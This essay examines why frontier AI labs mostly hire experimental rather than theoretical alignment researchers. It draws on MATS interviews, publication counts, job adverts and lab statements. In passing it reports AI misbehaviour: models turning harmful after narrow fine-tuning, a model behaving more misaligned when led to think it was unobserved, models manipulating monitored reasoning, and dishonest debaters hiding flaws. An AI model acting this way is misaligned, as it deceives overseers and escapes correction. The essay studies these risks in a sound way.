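# Why frontier AI labs mostly hire empirical rather than theoretical alignment researchers

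## Empirical, theoretical and conceptual alignment research

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Universities and non-profits do some of it, and a good deal happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The most relevant labs here are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They build what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 independent experts, calls general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Each model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical weights training adjusts step by step until the outputs fit the data.

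The safety teams at all three labs hire mostly people who run experiments on trained models, and few of their researchers do theory as their main work. The term "theory" covers several activities that have little in common besides mathematics.

### Three kinds of research

Empirical alignment researchers test claims by training, probing or measuring actual models. In work on "emergent misalignment", for example, researchers took finished language models, trained them a little further on one narrow bad habit, such as writing code with security holes, and then asked them about unrelated things. Some of these models gave harmful advice and produced extremist statements, although nobody had trained them to do either.

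Theoretical alignment research mainly produces definitions, theorems and formal models. For example, *Agent Incentives* (2021) represents an AI system and its environment as a diagram of causes and effects. It proves, without needing a trained model, which features of such a diagram determine whether the system could benefit from controlling a given part of its environment.

Conceptual research is reasoning about questions of risk and planning that neither experiments nor proofs can settle. One example is Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its overall approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. Writing it meant deciding which dangers to plan for and which defences to combine, for systems that did not yet exist.

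The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses the DeepMind document as an example of conceptual work, sorts research by how people evaluate it. He thinks empirical alignment work resembles normal science, in which researchers can ask whether an experiment was well designed, what else its interpretation predicts, and what to run next. In mathematics, people are fairly good at agreeing on whether a proof is correct. People evaluate conceptual work by thinking and arguing until they reach a view, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith considers this a weak method, pointing to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last far longer than in the sciences.

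Theoretical research doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A referee can check a theorem's proof line by line, but researchers often have to argue about whether its definitions capture anything about a real AI system. Carlsmith lists the original 2018 proposal for AI debate among his conceptual examples, even though it includes a proven theorem.

### The strands of theory

**Agent foundations** is the study of what makes something a goal-directed agent. Much of it starts from idealized agents, mathematical decision-makers with properties that real systems lack, such as unlimited computation. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can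 run AIXI. It is also separate from the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, asked what happens to an agent that is part of its environment, smaller than it and made of the same material. They were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Much of standard decision theory stops working for such an agent, as their "five-and-ten problem" shows. An agent that wants only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it can reason about its own source code. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

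The agent can still end up taking the five. Suppose it had a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". It would then take the five, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five, so more thinking does not help.

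Researchers can find and check a result like that on a whiteboard, without a language model, though whether it bears on trained networks is disputed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the case for such work in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, comparing it to chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal way to play by working back through the full tree of possible moves. The tree is far too big to build, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess, and without them it would be hard to justify trusting any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. They did not think good behaviour in tests, however extensive, was enough reason to trust a system smarter than its testers.

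**Complexity theory**, the study of how much computation problems require, is used in research on how a person can supervise an AI system whose work is too hard for the person to check. In AI debate, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a human judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the scheme in 2018 and showed that, with ideal debaters, a judge with modest computing power can use it to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

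Their debaters, however, had unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit. This left the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that its opponent has no efficient way to find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), one system breaks a claim into subclaims and the other only assigns probabilities to them. The first may then claim that a probability is wrong in a particular direction. The method is useful for problems that break down in a sufficiently stable way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol that covers exactly the same problems, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026)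 removes the second debater.

Researchers also use learning theory, the mathematics of what one can infer from limited data, to try to prove that a training process with enough good human data, time and network capacity must produce a system that meets some specification. They can work on both kinds of proof without running any models. They need models when they want to test whether real networks behave anything like the ideal players in the theorem.

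**Causal models of incentives** also need no trained model, though they do need a description of the system. The researcher draws a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the system's decision, facts about the world and the system's utility (the score it tries to raise), and arrows showing what affects what. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a system has an incentive to intervene on some part of the world essentially if a path of arrows leads from that part to the utility. For example, a question-answering system might earn reward when its predictions come true. If people read the predictions and act on them, an arrow runs from the answer to people's behaviour and another from their behaviour to the reward, so the system could gain by giving self-fulfilling answers. Scoring it only on answers that nobody reads removes that path.

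One can identify incentives from a causal diagram without knowing any numbers, which is both the method's appeal and its main limitation. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that a diagram does not show which of two incentives is stronger, and that someone must already know the causal structure to draw it.

**The mathematical theory of trained networks** has turned from proving what is possible towards predicting what networks do, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Classical learning theory gave guarantees for simple models, but neural networks learn and generalise better than those guarantees can explain. Theorists now look for laws that hold on average and test them against measurements. Some study simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, or the limit of infinitely wide networks. Others look for regularities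 such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. Simon and colleagues want experiments to verify every major development, and note that this is easy in principle because a researcher can record every weight at every training step. They acknowledge that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

Research in this strand involves measuring neural networks, though small ones are often enough. Its theorists work more like experimental physicists than like Demski and Garrabrant.

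### Where the line blurs

Singular learning theory is a good example of mathematics that guides experiments. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over two decades to explain how a class of learning systems that includes neural networks generalises. Most of its theorems concern Bayesian inference, which updates a probability distribution over all possible weights. Engineers instead train networks by repeatedly adjusting a single set of weights to reduce error, and the two methods can produce different results. Even so, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes what networks learn, lists experiments that the theory has usefully guided. In one of them, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recounts, Hoogland and colleagues used a quantity from the theory to identify distinct stages in the training of transformers, the type of network behind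 today's language models. It is hard to say whether researchers who do this kind of work are theorists.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a network's internal parts carry out, raises the same difficulty. The daily work is experimental, with researchers altering a component and watching what changes. But the field also needs a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, which is a mathematical question with its own literature. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), researchers also differ in their goals, with some wanting to deploy systems safely and others wanting a complete science of neural networks. Simon and colleagues call interpretability the biology of deep learning and hope that their own field will be its physics.

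Questions also change category over time. Carlsmith observes that ideas about deceptive models and about oversight, which people first discussed without experiments, became testable as models improved. Any count of theorists therefore depends on how one defines the categories. The sensible rule is to classify researchers by their main output, so someone who reads singular learning theory to choose experiments counts as an empirical researcher.

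### How the work came to be divided

Early alignment theory was developed mostly outside industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and the institute turned to alignment. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, and published a research agenda in December 2014. The supporting papers listed in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) covered topics such as idealized decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty and value learning. MIRI kept the work formal because little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would be built, according to its *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*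 page.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016 by researchers mostly at Google and OpenAI, framed the subject around the machine-learning systems of the day. MIRI also started a machine-learning agenda alongside its agent foundations work, and saw a fair bit of overlap between both agendas and the paper's. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 its leader, Nate Soares, wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was referring to the engineering-heavy research, though people sometimes take MIRI's troubles as evidence against pure theory.

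Meanwhile, large language models gave alignment researchers something to experiment on. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 for doing theory first, because most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems could hardly begin without working designs. Language models were not smarter than humans in general, but they could follow instructions, write code and mislead their users, and the companies that trained them built safety teams to study them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. MIRI, by contrast, began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023, having concluded that the research, both at MIRI and in the wider field, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). Its total budget was between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year in 2019–2023. It closed its agent foundations team in mid-2024, and Demski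 (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he was out of a job and applying for grants.

The best-known employer of agent-foundations researchers left the field while the labs were recruiting other kinds of researchers. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, found in interviews that the labs' safety teams most wanted "Iterators", its name for strong empiricists who work through experiments quickly.

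Why alignment teams at frontier labs lean so far towards experiment is a separate question from whether they should. A lab might hire few theorists because their work is not useful, because its managers cannot tell good theory from bad, or because they expect someone else to fund it. An explanation may also apply to only some strands of theory. If labs favour experimenters because only labs have the newest models to experiment on, that could explain why they hire few people in agent foundations, who do not need a model. It would not explain a shortage of people who work on the mathematics of trained networks, since they could use those models too.

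## What the hiring record shows

Interviews, published papers, job advertisements and rough estimates of staff numbers all suggest that the labs mostly hire experimenters, though none of these sources directly counts theorists.

### What employers told MATS

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in AI safety. They wanted to know what kinds of people the field was short of, and they described three types. Iterators are fast experimenters. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and set new research directions. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

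Interviewees at the labs most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning. Their safety teams had a large backlog of experiments to run, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Almost every role also required strong software engineering skills, because new staff have to navigate an enormous codebase. After Iterators, the labs most wanted Amplifiers. Few organisations of any kind were interested in Connectors, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of good ideas. A member of the MATS team later said that for every 50 extra Iterators, many interviewees wanted about ten Amplifiers as managers and only one or two Connectors.

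Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so "Connector" does not mean "theorist". Frontier labs employ some Connectors, but not many. Of the four examples that yams and colleagues give (Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner), two were at frontier labs the following year. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the whole field, Hubinger led a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, and Turner worked at Google DeepMind.

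Pure theory comes up only in a footnote, where yams and colleagues say they believe there are few opportunities for theoretical research that is not about AI built with roughly today's methods. This was their view of jobs and funding across the field, and they did not attribute it to the labs. If labs rarely want Connectors, who can run experiments, they are presumably even less interested in people who cannot. This inference is reasonable, but yams and colleagues did not test it in the interviews.

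The low demand for Connectors may also reflect how organisations work more than what Connectors are worth. Most small safety organisations form around one Connector's idea and then need people to carry it out. A commenter on the MATS findings compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Universities, which are less tied to a single research programme, rated Connectors more highly than the labs did. The universities particularly valued research connecting today's language models to older ideas about artificial intelligence.

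Another objection to the ranking came from a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, who said the team's most important vacancy was for managers. The team also relied heavily on research engineers, without whom one of its main papers would have been impossible. This is a fair objection to the claim that labs always want Iterators most, but it does not suggest any unmet demand for theorists.

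MATS held 23 more interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical teams still strongly preferred Iterators, though most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Many also lacked senior people to supervise new staff, so they looked for researchers who could work independently from the start.

The later interviews also showed that labs separate safety research from implementation. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementers put them into products, where a change that makes a model less harmful must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. Implementation requires years of software experience, and labs mostly fill implementation jobs from their existing engineering staff. Outsiders therefore enter mainly through research, which is also where labs would have to create positions for theorists.

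Both sets of interviews are weak as measurements. MATS describes the 2025 findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and one person conducted and analysed all 23 interviews. The 2024 interviewees were anonymous, and MATS did not publish how many people in either round worked at labs or how many held each view. MATS was also trying to decide what sort of candidates to train, which is a question about the next few hires. A manager with a backlog of experiments could ask for ten more Iterators and still think the field needs more theory.

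### What the labs published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for every paper on safe AI development that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 80 and put each in the category that fit it best.

| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
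| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues don't give agent foundations a separate row. They put it under safety by design, together with attempts to build AI systems with formal proofs of safety and attempts to copy the human brain in software. So at most two of the 80 papers were mainly about agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues' example of relevant work is a 2022 paper by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt on agents that respect certain constraints instead of pursuing a goal as efficiently as possible.

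The categories describe a paper's subject, and a paper on almost any of these subjects could consist of experiments or proofs, so 3% is not the share of theory. AI debate, for example, comes under human feedback, the largest category, so a paper of pure complexity theory such as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* would be counted alongside experiments on chatbots. Theoretical work on getting a model to reveal what it knows comes under honest AI. The count is good evidence that the labs published very little on agent foundations, but it doesn't reliably measure the other strands of theory.

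The search also missed some papers. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, where they required a lab employee as first author and certain safety terms in the title. This could easily miss a university paper with a lab theorist as second author. They acknowledge a similar omission in multi-agent safety. The count there is zero, although Google DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research and its staff had published relevant work.

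Labs also don't publish all of their research. They may not want to help competitors or people trying to break their safeguards, or they may not want the trouble of writing a paper. The commercial and security reasons apply most strongly to methods that someone could use on a current model. Agent foundations research rarely produces such methods, so the unpublished work probably includes more experiments than theorems, though nobody outside the labs can check this.

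The figures are now more than two years old, and the labs' priorities have moved since. The count included no papers on controlling untrusted AIs, which means stopping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. By 2025, Arb Research listed teams working on this at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the labs can evidently take up a neglected subject quickly. Control also suits experiments, since researchers can set one model to sabotage a task and measure how often another catches it.

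Arb Research also lists selected 2025 output from each lab, which is the nearest thing to an update. Google DeepMind's list has 14 items, mostly on interpretability, evaluations and monitoring a model's written reasoning, plus a few strategy documents. Judging by the titles, none is mainly mathematical. But elsewhere the same review lists *Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, and it names Brown-Cohen among Google DeepMind's safety staff, so the lab's theoretical work is easy to overlook if one reads only the list under its name.

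### What Google DeepMind asks of applicants

Job advertisements show what a lab wants now, whereas published papers reflect hiring decisions from years earlier. Google DeepMind has described its requirements in some detail.

In Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement from July, applicants need a degree in computer science or a related engineering field, or equivalent practical experience. They also need three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and experience of working with research teams. Ideally they will have trained large models and done applied research on making frontier systems safer. The priority areas are:

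- deep alignment, which includes finding and fixing the sources of misalignment in future Gemini models;
- stress-testing the alignment of models;
- interpretability of language models;
- control of AI agents;
- amplified oversight, meaning ways to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

Google DeepMind's advertisement for a research engineer does not mention proofs, formal models or mathematical training. It does mention debate, as a technique for training very capable systems. An emphasis on engineering is to be expected for this role, but Google DeepMind used the same advertisement to recruit research scientists and listed no separate requirements for them.

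Farquhar and Shah (2026), who run the team, say more explicitly in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that a researcher has to be a fairly skilled engineer. Farquhar is familiar with theory, since his 2022 paper served as an example of work close to agent foundations. The team thinks of everyone as a "member of technical staff", with some people closer to engineers and others closer to scientists.

Farquhar and Shah mostly care about how productive someone is with AI coding agents, programs that write and run code on request. Candidates may use them without limit in every engineering interview, and most who don't will probably fail. The process begins with a CV and a short note, followed by a brief screening interview without the usual coding puzzles. A fairly small number of candidates then have about four more interviews, and the few who pass meet particular teams.

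Coding agents might make it easier for a mathematician to qualify, since they do much of the typing, but how much easier is unclear. Teams told MATS in 2025 that senior engineers got far more out of these tools than junior ones, because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed. Someone who has mainly written proofs would start with the same disadvantage as a junior engineer.

The team's previous big recruitment round, in early 2025, had a similar emphasis. Google DeepMind planned to hire mostly engineers at first and a more even mix later in the year. Research scientists did not need a doctorate if they could show comparable research skill. But the team also wanted people who could reason about AI systems that nobody had built yet. One sample question was whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", which roughly means behaving in a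 way that steers how training changes it. The question had no correct answer, and the interviewers wanted to see how candidates approached a confusing, badly specified problem.

That is a test of conceptual reasoning, not mathematics, though a good theorist might do well on it. The team's public goals for 2025 didn't include any theorems either. Even for debate, the goal was to show experimentally that some version of it beats strong alternatives on a realistic, challenging task.

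Farquhar and Shah, of Google DeepMind, believe that conceptual arguments about future systems drive their team's work more than they drive work at Anthropic or OpenAI. If they are right, even a lab with unusual room for non-experimental thinking expects its researchers to be engineers. But this is their impression of their competitors, and they gave it while trying to attract applicants.

### Counting the staff

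Estimates of staff numbers are rough and depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most specific ones, with about 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of 620 in the field. The author used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then estimated their size from their websites. Readers objected that this misses many people in universities and companies who work on safety without calling it that. The table also contains at least one error, listing the same organisation twice with different numbers.

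With those cautions, the figures for theory are small everywhere. Excluding MIRI's closed team, three groups are labelled "agent foundations", with eight people in total. The Alignment Research Center, labelled "theoretical AI safety research", adds another four. These 12 people make up about 2% of the field. At that rate, the labs' 85 safety researchers would include one or two theorists.

A lab with hardly any theorists is not much different from the rest of the field, so the pattern may not need an explanation specific to companies. But the field may have few theorists partly because its largest employers do not hire them.

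The 2% is certainly too low, because *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts each organisation in a single category. It counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, whatever they work on. It counts the UK government's AI Security Institute under evaluations, although Arb Research credits the institute with funding five to ten people who try to prove that safety methods would work given enough resources.

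Arb Research avoids this problem by estimating staff for each line of research, wherever they work. Of the eight theoretical lines for which it gives a figure, none has more than about ten people. Together they have between 14 and 73, with some double counting because people such as the theorist John Wentworth appear under more than one. It gives no estimate for agent foundations itself. By comparison, more than 100 people build safeguards such as filters and monitors around finished models, and more than 500 "in some sense" adjust models' behaviour through further training. The last figure is far larger than the 85 safety staff at the three labs because it includes the teams that prepare commercial models for release. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the difference is so large that even big errors would not eliminate it.

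None of these estimates shows how many theorists work inside the labs, but team names give a little evidence. Arb Research lists 13 teams at Anthropic, including interpretability, control, alignment evaluations and model welfare, and none has a name that suggests theory. The same is true of OpenAI's team names. Google DeepMind, however, has the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal diagrams to analyse what AI systems have reason to do.

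Team names don't reliably show what kind of work their members do, though. Arb Research lists Carlsmith, the philosopher who distinguishes conceptual from empirical alignment research, among Anthropic's staff, but the list of teams alone gives no sign that the company employed him. A mathematician with a general title such as "member of technical staff" would be just as hard to spot. Since Arb Research puts safety staff below 5% of the workforce at every lab it compares, a handful of such people could noticeably change the proportions of empirical and theoretical researchers.

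There is even less information about who applies. yams and colleagues noticed that many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes when few organisations wanted to hire them. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" without very good ideas. This suggests a surplus of inexperienced conceptual researchers, but we can infer little from it about, for example, complexity theorists with university posts, who may never have considered working at a lab.

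Employers' preferences also affect who is available to hire later. After the 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favor Iterators in its selection, partly because they were easier to place in jobs. A lab recruiting MATS graduates would then have fewer theorists to choose from, even if it had no preference against them. To tell whether labs rejected theorists or few theorists applied, one would need to know how many applied and how many received offers.

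## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about theory

All three companies have written about how they weigh experiments against theory. They all favour people who work with real models, but for different reasons. OpenAI's main reason conflicts with Google DeepMind's.

### Anthropic

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic argued that scientists rarely make fast progress unless they stay close to what they are studying and keep checking their ideas against it. In AI safety, this mostly means training models and testing them. Anthropic added that there are so many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and possible remedies that it is hard to explore them "from the armchair alone". Researchers who try can easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

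Anthropic concluded that research grounded in experiments would have the most relevance and impact. It still saw a place for theoretical and conceptual research, and thought good experiments often make it possible to do both better.

To support the second claim, Anthropic gave an example from the history of neural networks. For a long time, researchers assumed on theoretical grounds that local minima might prevent networks from learning. A local minimum is a point in training where every small change to the network increases its error, even though a larger change could reduce it. Networks learned anyway, but adversarial examples surprised researchers. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong.

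The example contains one false alarm and one missed problem, which fits Anthropic's claim. But Anthropic did not say how often theorists had been right about neural networks. The false alarm, about local minima, was also an expectation about practice rather than a theorem. A complexity theorist who proves that an honest debater can win isn't trying to guess which failures will occur, so the false alarm is weak evidence against that kind of theory.

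Anthropic also thought it would be extremely hard to plan safety methods in advance, and described its own research plans as short-term bets. It did not know how difficult alignment would be. Existing techniques might be nearly sufficient, or the problem might be impossible to solve, and Anthropic hoped experiments would help show which. But a model could pass every test while only appearing safe, so, as Anthropic acknowledged, the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

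Anthropic's answer was mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic expected these two cases to be very difficult to tell apart with interpretability and nearly impossible with other approaches. Those presumably include theory, though Anthropic did not say why theory couldn't help.

Its later statements have much the same emphasis. For *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team which open problems they thought important. It grouped most of the answers under six headings, none of them for theory: evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment, understanding what models are "thinking", control, scalable oversight and robustness to attack. The section on oversight does use mathematical notation to describe one problem, in which nobody can observe the true measure of success and a clever model could learn to exploit a flawed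 substitute. Anthropic suggested building test cases with real models, whereas a theorist might ask when the flaw can be corrected in principle. Anthropic also said that the list was not comprehensive, so the absence of theory is only weak evidence of what the team thinks.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized a familiar argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power because developers train them on many different goals and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. A model would therefore learn to seek power in general and eventually seek it at people's expense. Amodei thinks this is a vague story about incentives that people mistake for a proof. He believes people who don't build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often such stories turn out to be wrong. More than a decade of working with these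 systems has made him "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking".

Amodei is criticising conceptual research here. He complains that the informal argument hides assumptions, such as the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal. A mathematician could agree and reply that the best way to find hidden assumptions is to write the argument out formally. Researchers who draw causal diagrams of incentives are trying to do roughly that.

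Amodei accepts a weaker version of the worry, and some of his reasons also count against relying too heavily on experiments. He expects training to contain a great many traps and fears that some will be visible only when it is too late, especially once systems become more powerful than people. Tests may not reveal these traps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, recognised some of the company's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal state to make it think that nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour became more misaligned.

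Amodei again proposes looking inside the model, so that researchers can work out what it would do in situations they cannot test. The ability to make such predictions is a large part of what one would want from a theory, and Anthropic hopes to gain it by studying the internal workings of trained networks.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's argument depends more on how AI progresses. In early 2025 it published *How we think about safety and alignment*, whose reasoning runs roughly as follows:

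1. Progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks, is continuous. The first AGI will be one in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.
3. Laboratory tests are not enough to learn from, so developers should also release systems step by step and study what happens.

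OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, which a company could practice for only by treating its current systems as more dangerous than they seemed. It says it now treats safety as a science and learns from releases "rather than just theoretical principles", an approach it calls "iterative deployment".

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer rely on mathematical proofs of safety, and he found it strange to give up any tool (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI's wording is milder, since the word "just" leaves room for theory. OpenAI says future AI might make formal verification practical, where formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. It also warns that lessons from earlier models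 are "not definitive" for later ones.

The third step is an argument for releasing products. A company could employ hundreds of experimenters and never sell anything, so the case for experiments depends on the first two steps.

MIRI published a critical reply, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The reply calls OpenAI's use of "continuous" unclear. Forecasters usually mean that progress follows the trend projected from past data, which can be very steep. OpenAI itself expects AGI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The reply argues that predicting an upheaval of that size would not make it manageable, and that if OpenAI meant change would be slow and gradual, it was contradicting its own forecast.

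The author also objected to the idea that companies can learn about alignment only by building ever more powerful models, because scientists can test a theory against observations they already have. For example, the history of life over the past 50,000 years supports the principle that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. The author argued that if an experiment might kill everyone, a company should wait until it knows how to avoid that, and should have to prove that its plan is safe.

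This criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also wants to test dangerous behaviour in secure settings before it appears in the world. It also defends theory as a reason to stop building AI, which is different from arguing for employing theorists. MIRI had by then closed its own agent foundations team.

### Do the lessons carry over?

OpenAI's argument requires that capabilities rise smoothly and that developers can learn something reliable about the next model from safety methods that work on the current one. A smooth rise in capabilities does not guarantee that they can. Amodei describes the growth of AI's cognitive abilities as smooth and unyielding, but still expects new pitfalls as systems surpass people. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that scaling made AI better in predictable ways, but also that large models differed from small ones through "sudden, unpredictable changes".

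The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that AI capabilities improve smoothly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the Deep Research tool as plausible jumps within OpenAI's own products. He supports iterative deployment for now, but his main worry is that the same future capabilities may make failures dangerous and cause existing safeguards to fail at the same time. Similarly, Trager told Nolan that releasing systems step by step works best when the steps are small and frequent, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's would be.

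In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes what has happened to the company's main method for checking how its models generalise. Staff monitor the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer, looking for signs of trouble. To avoid giving models a direct incentive to hide bad intentions in their reasoning, OpenAI rewards the results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself.

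Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much smarter even when they don't write any reasoning down.

A safety method that OpenAI adopted for one generation of models is weakening in later ones, as a critic of the second step would expect. But the decline has been gradual, and OpenAI found it by running evaluations on its current models. This is a good reason to keep measuring, though the next method to fail may not fail gradually.

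### Pachocki's argument from missing theory

Pachocki's case for experiments is that the study of deep learning is "largely an experimental science". OpenAI tries to make testable predictions, but its large training runs are themselves experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. His argument does not depend on AI advancing in small steps. If AI development continues on its current path, he expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three years.

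He thinks the fundamental difficulty in alignment is generalisation, meaning whether a model will apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike any it has met. Developers currently have two main kinds of method. They can reward a model for following written principles, but this depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. They can also encourage it to draw on the well-behaved characters in its training text, but enough further training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to suit the goal.

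Developers could use a theory of generalisation to predict when each failure is likely. Pachocki says no satisfactory theory exists, and researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks the ability to test alignment methods is arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

This is a better argument for hiring experimenters than the one from continuity, because it still works if progress is uneven. Pachocki also grants that the right theory would be very valuable. The argument's weak point is the forecast that nobody will find such a theory soon, which he does not defend in detail. Simon and colleagues are much more hopeful about a scientific theory of deep learning. The forecast could also be self-fulfilling, because a lab that expects no theory for years will hire few people to look for one, and the theory will then take longer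 to find.

### Google DeepMind

Farquhar and Shah, of Google DeepMind's safety team, expect that much of the work on current systems won't generalise to the systems that pose significant risks. This is why their team relies so much on conceptual arguments.

The future systems they usually have in mind would have roughly human-level "raw intelligence", not superintelligence, and would speed up progress through other advantages, such as working faster than people. The team's work includes honeypot evaluations, which tempt a model to misbehave and record whether it does. Farquhar and Shah don't expect these to matter much for current systems or for superintelligence, but think they could matter for systems in between.

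They also admit that their focus has probably made the team late to some valuable work on present systems, including work inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that training mainly selects among characters a model has already learned from text. Amodei cites Anthropic's research on personas as evidence against the simple theoretical picture of AI, so on this subject a rival had gained something by looking closely at existing models.

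The admission supports Anthropic's warning about armchair theorizing. But a team that makes the opposite mistake, neglecting a future danger because current models show no sign of it, may not find out until the danger arrives. Labs will therefore probably have more examples of the first mistake, regardless of which is more common.

In 2022 Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told a prospective applicant that he could imagine hiring someone who was rather bad at coding but excellent at conceptual reasoning, because his team had many mainly conceptual projects. He would still want that person to know some machine learning, because he did not trust people with very little understanding of how AI systems work in practice to reach the right answer through conceptual reasoning.

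By 2026 the team's engineering requirement for researchers seems to have become stricter. Farquhar and Shah also expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. This could make its daily work more like that of the other two labs, even if its reasons stay different.

### Where the labs differ

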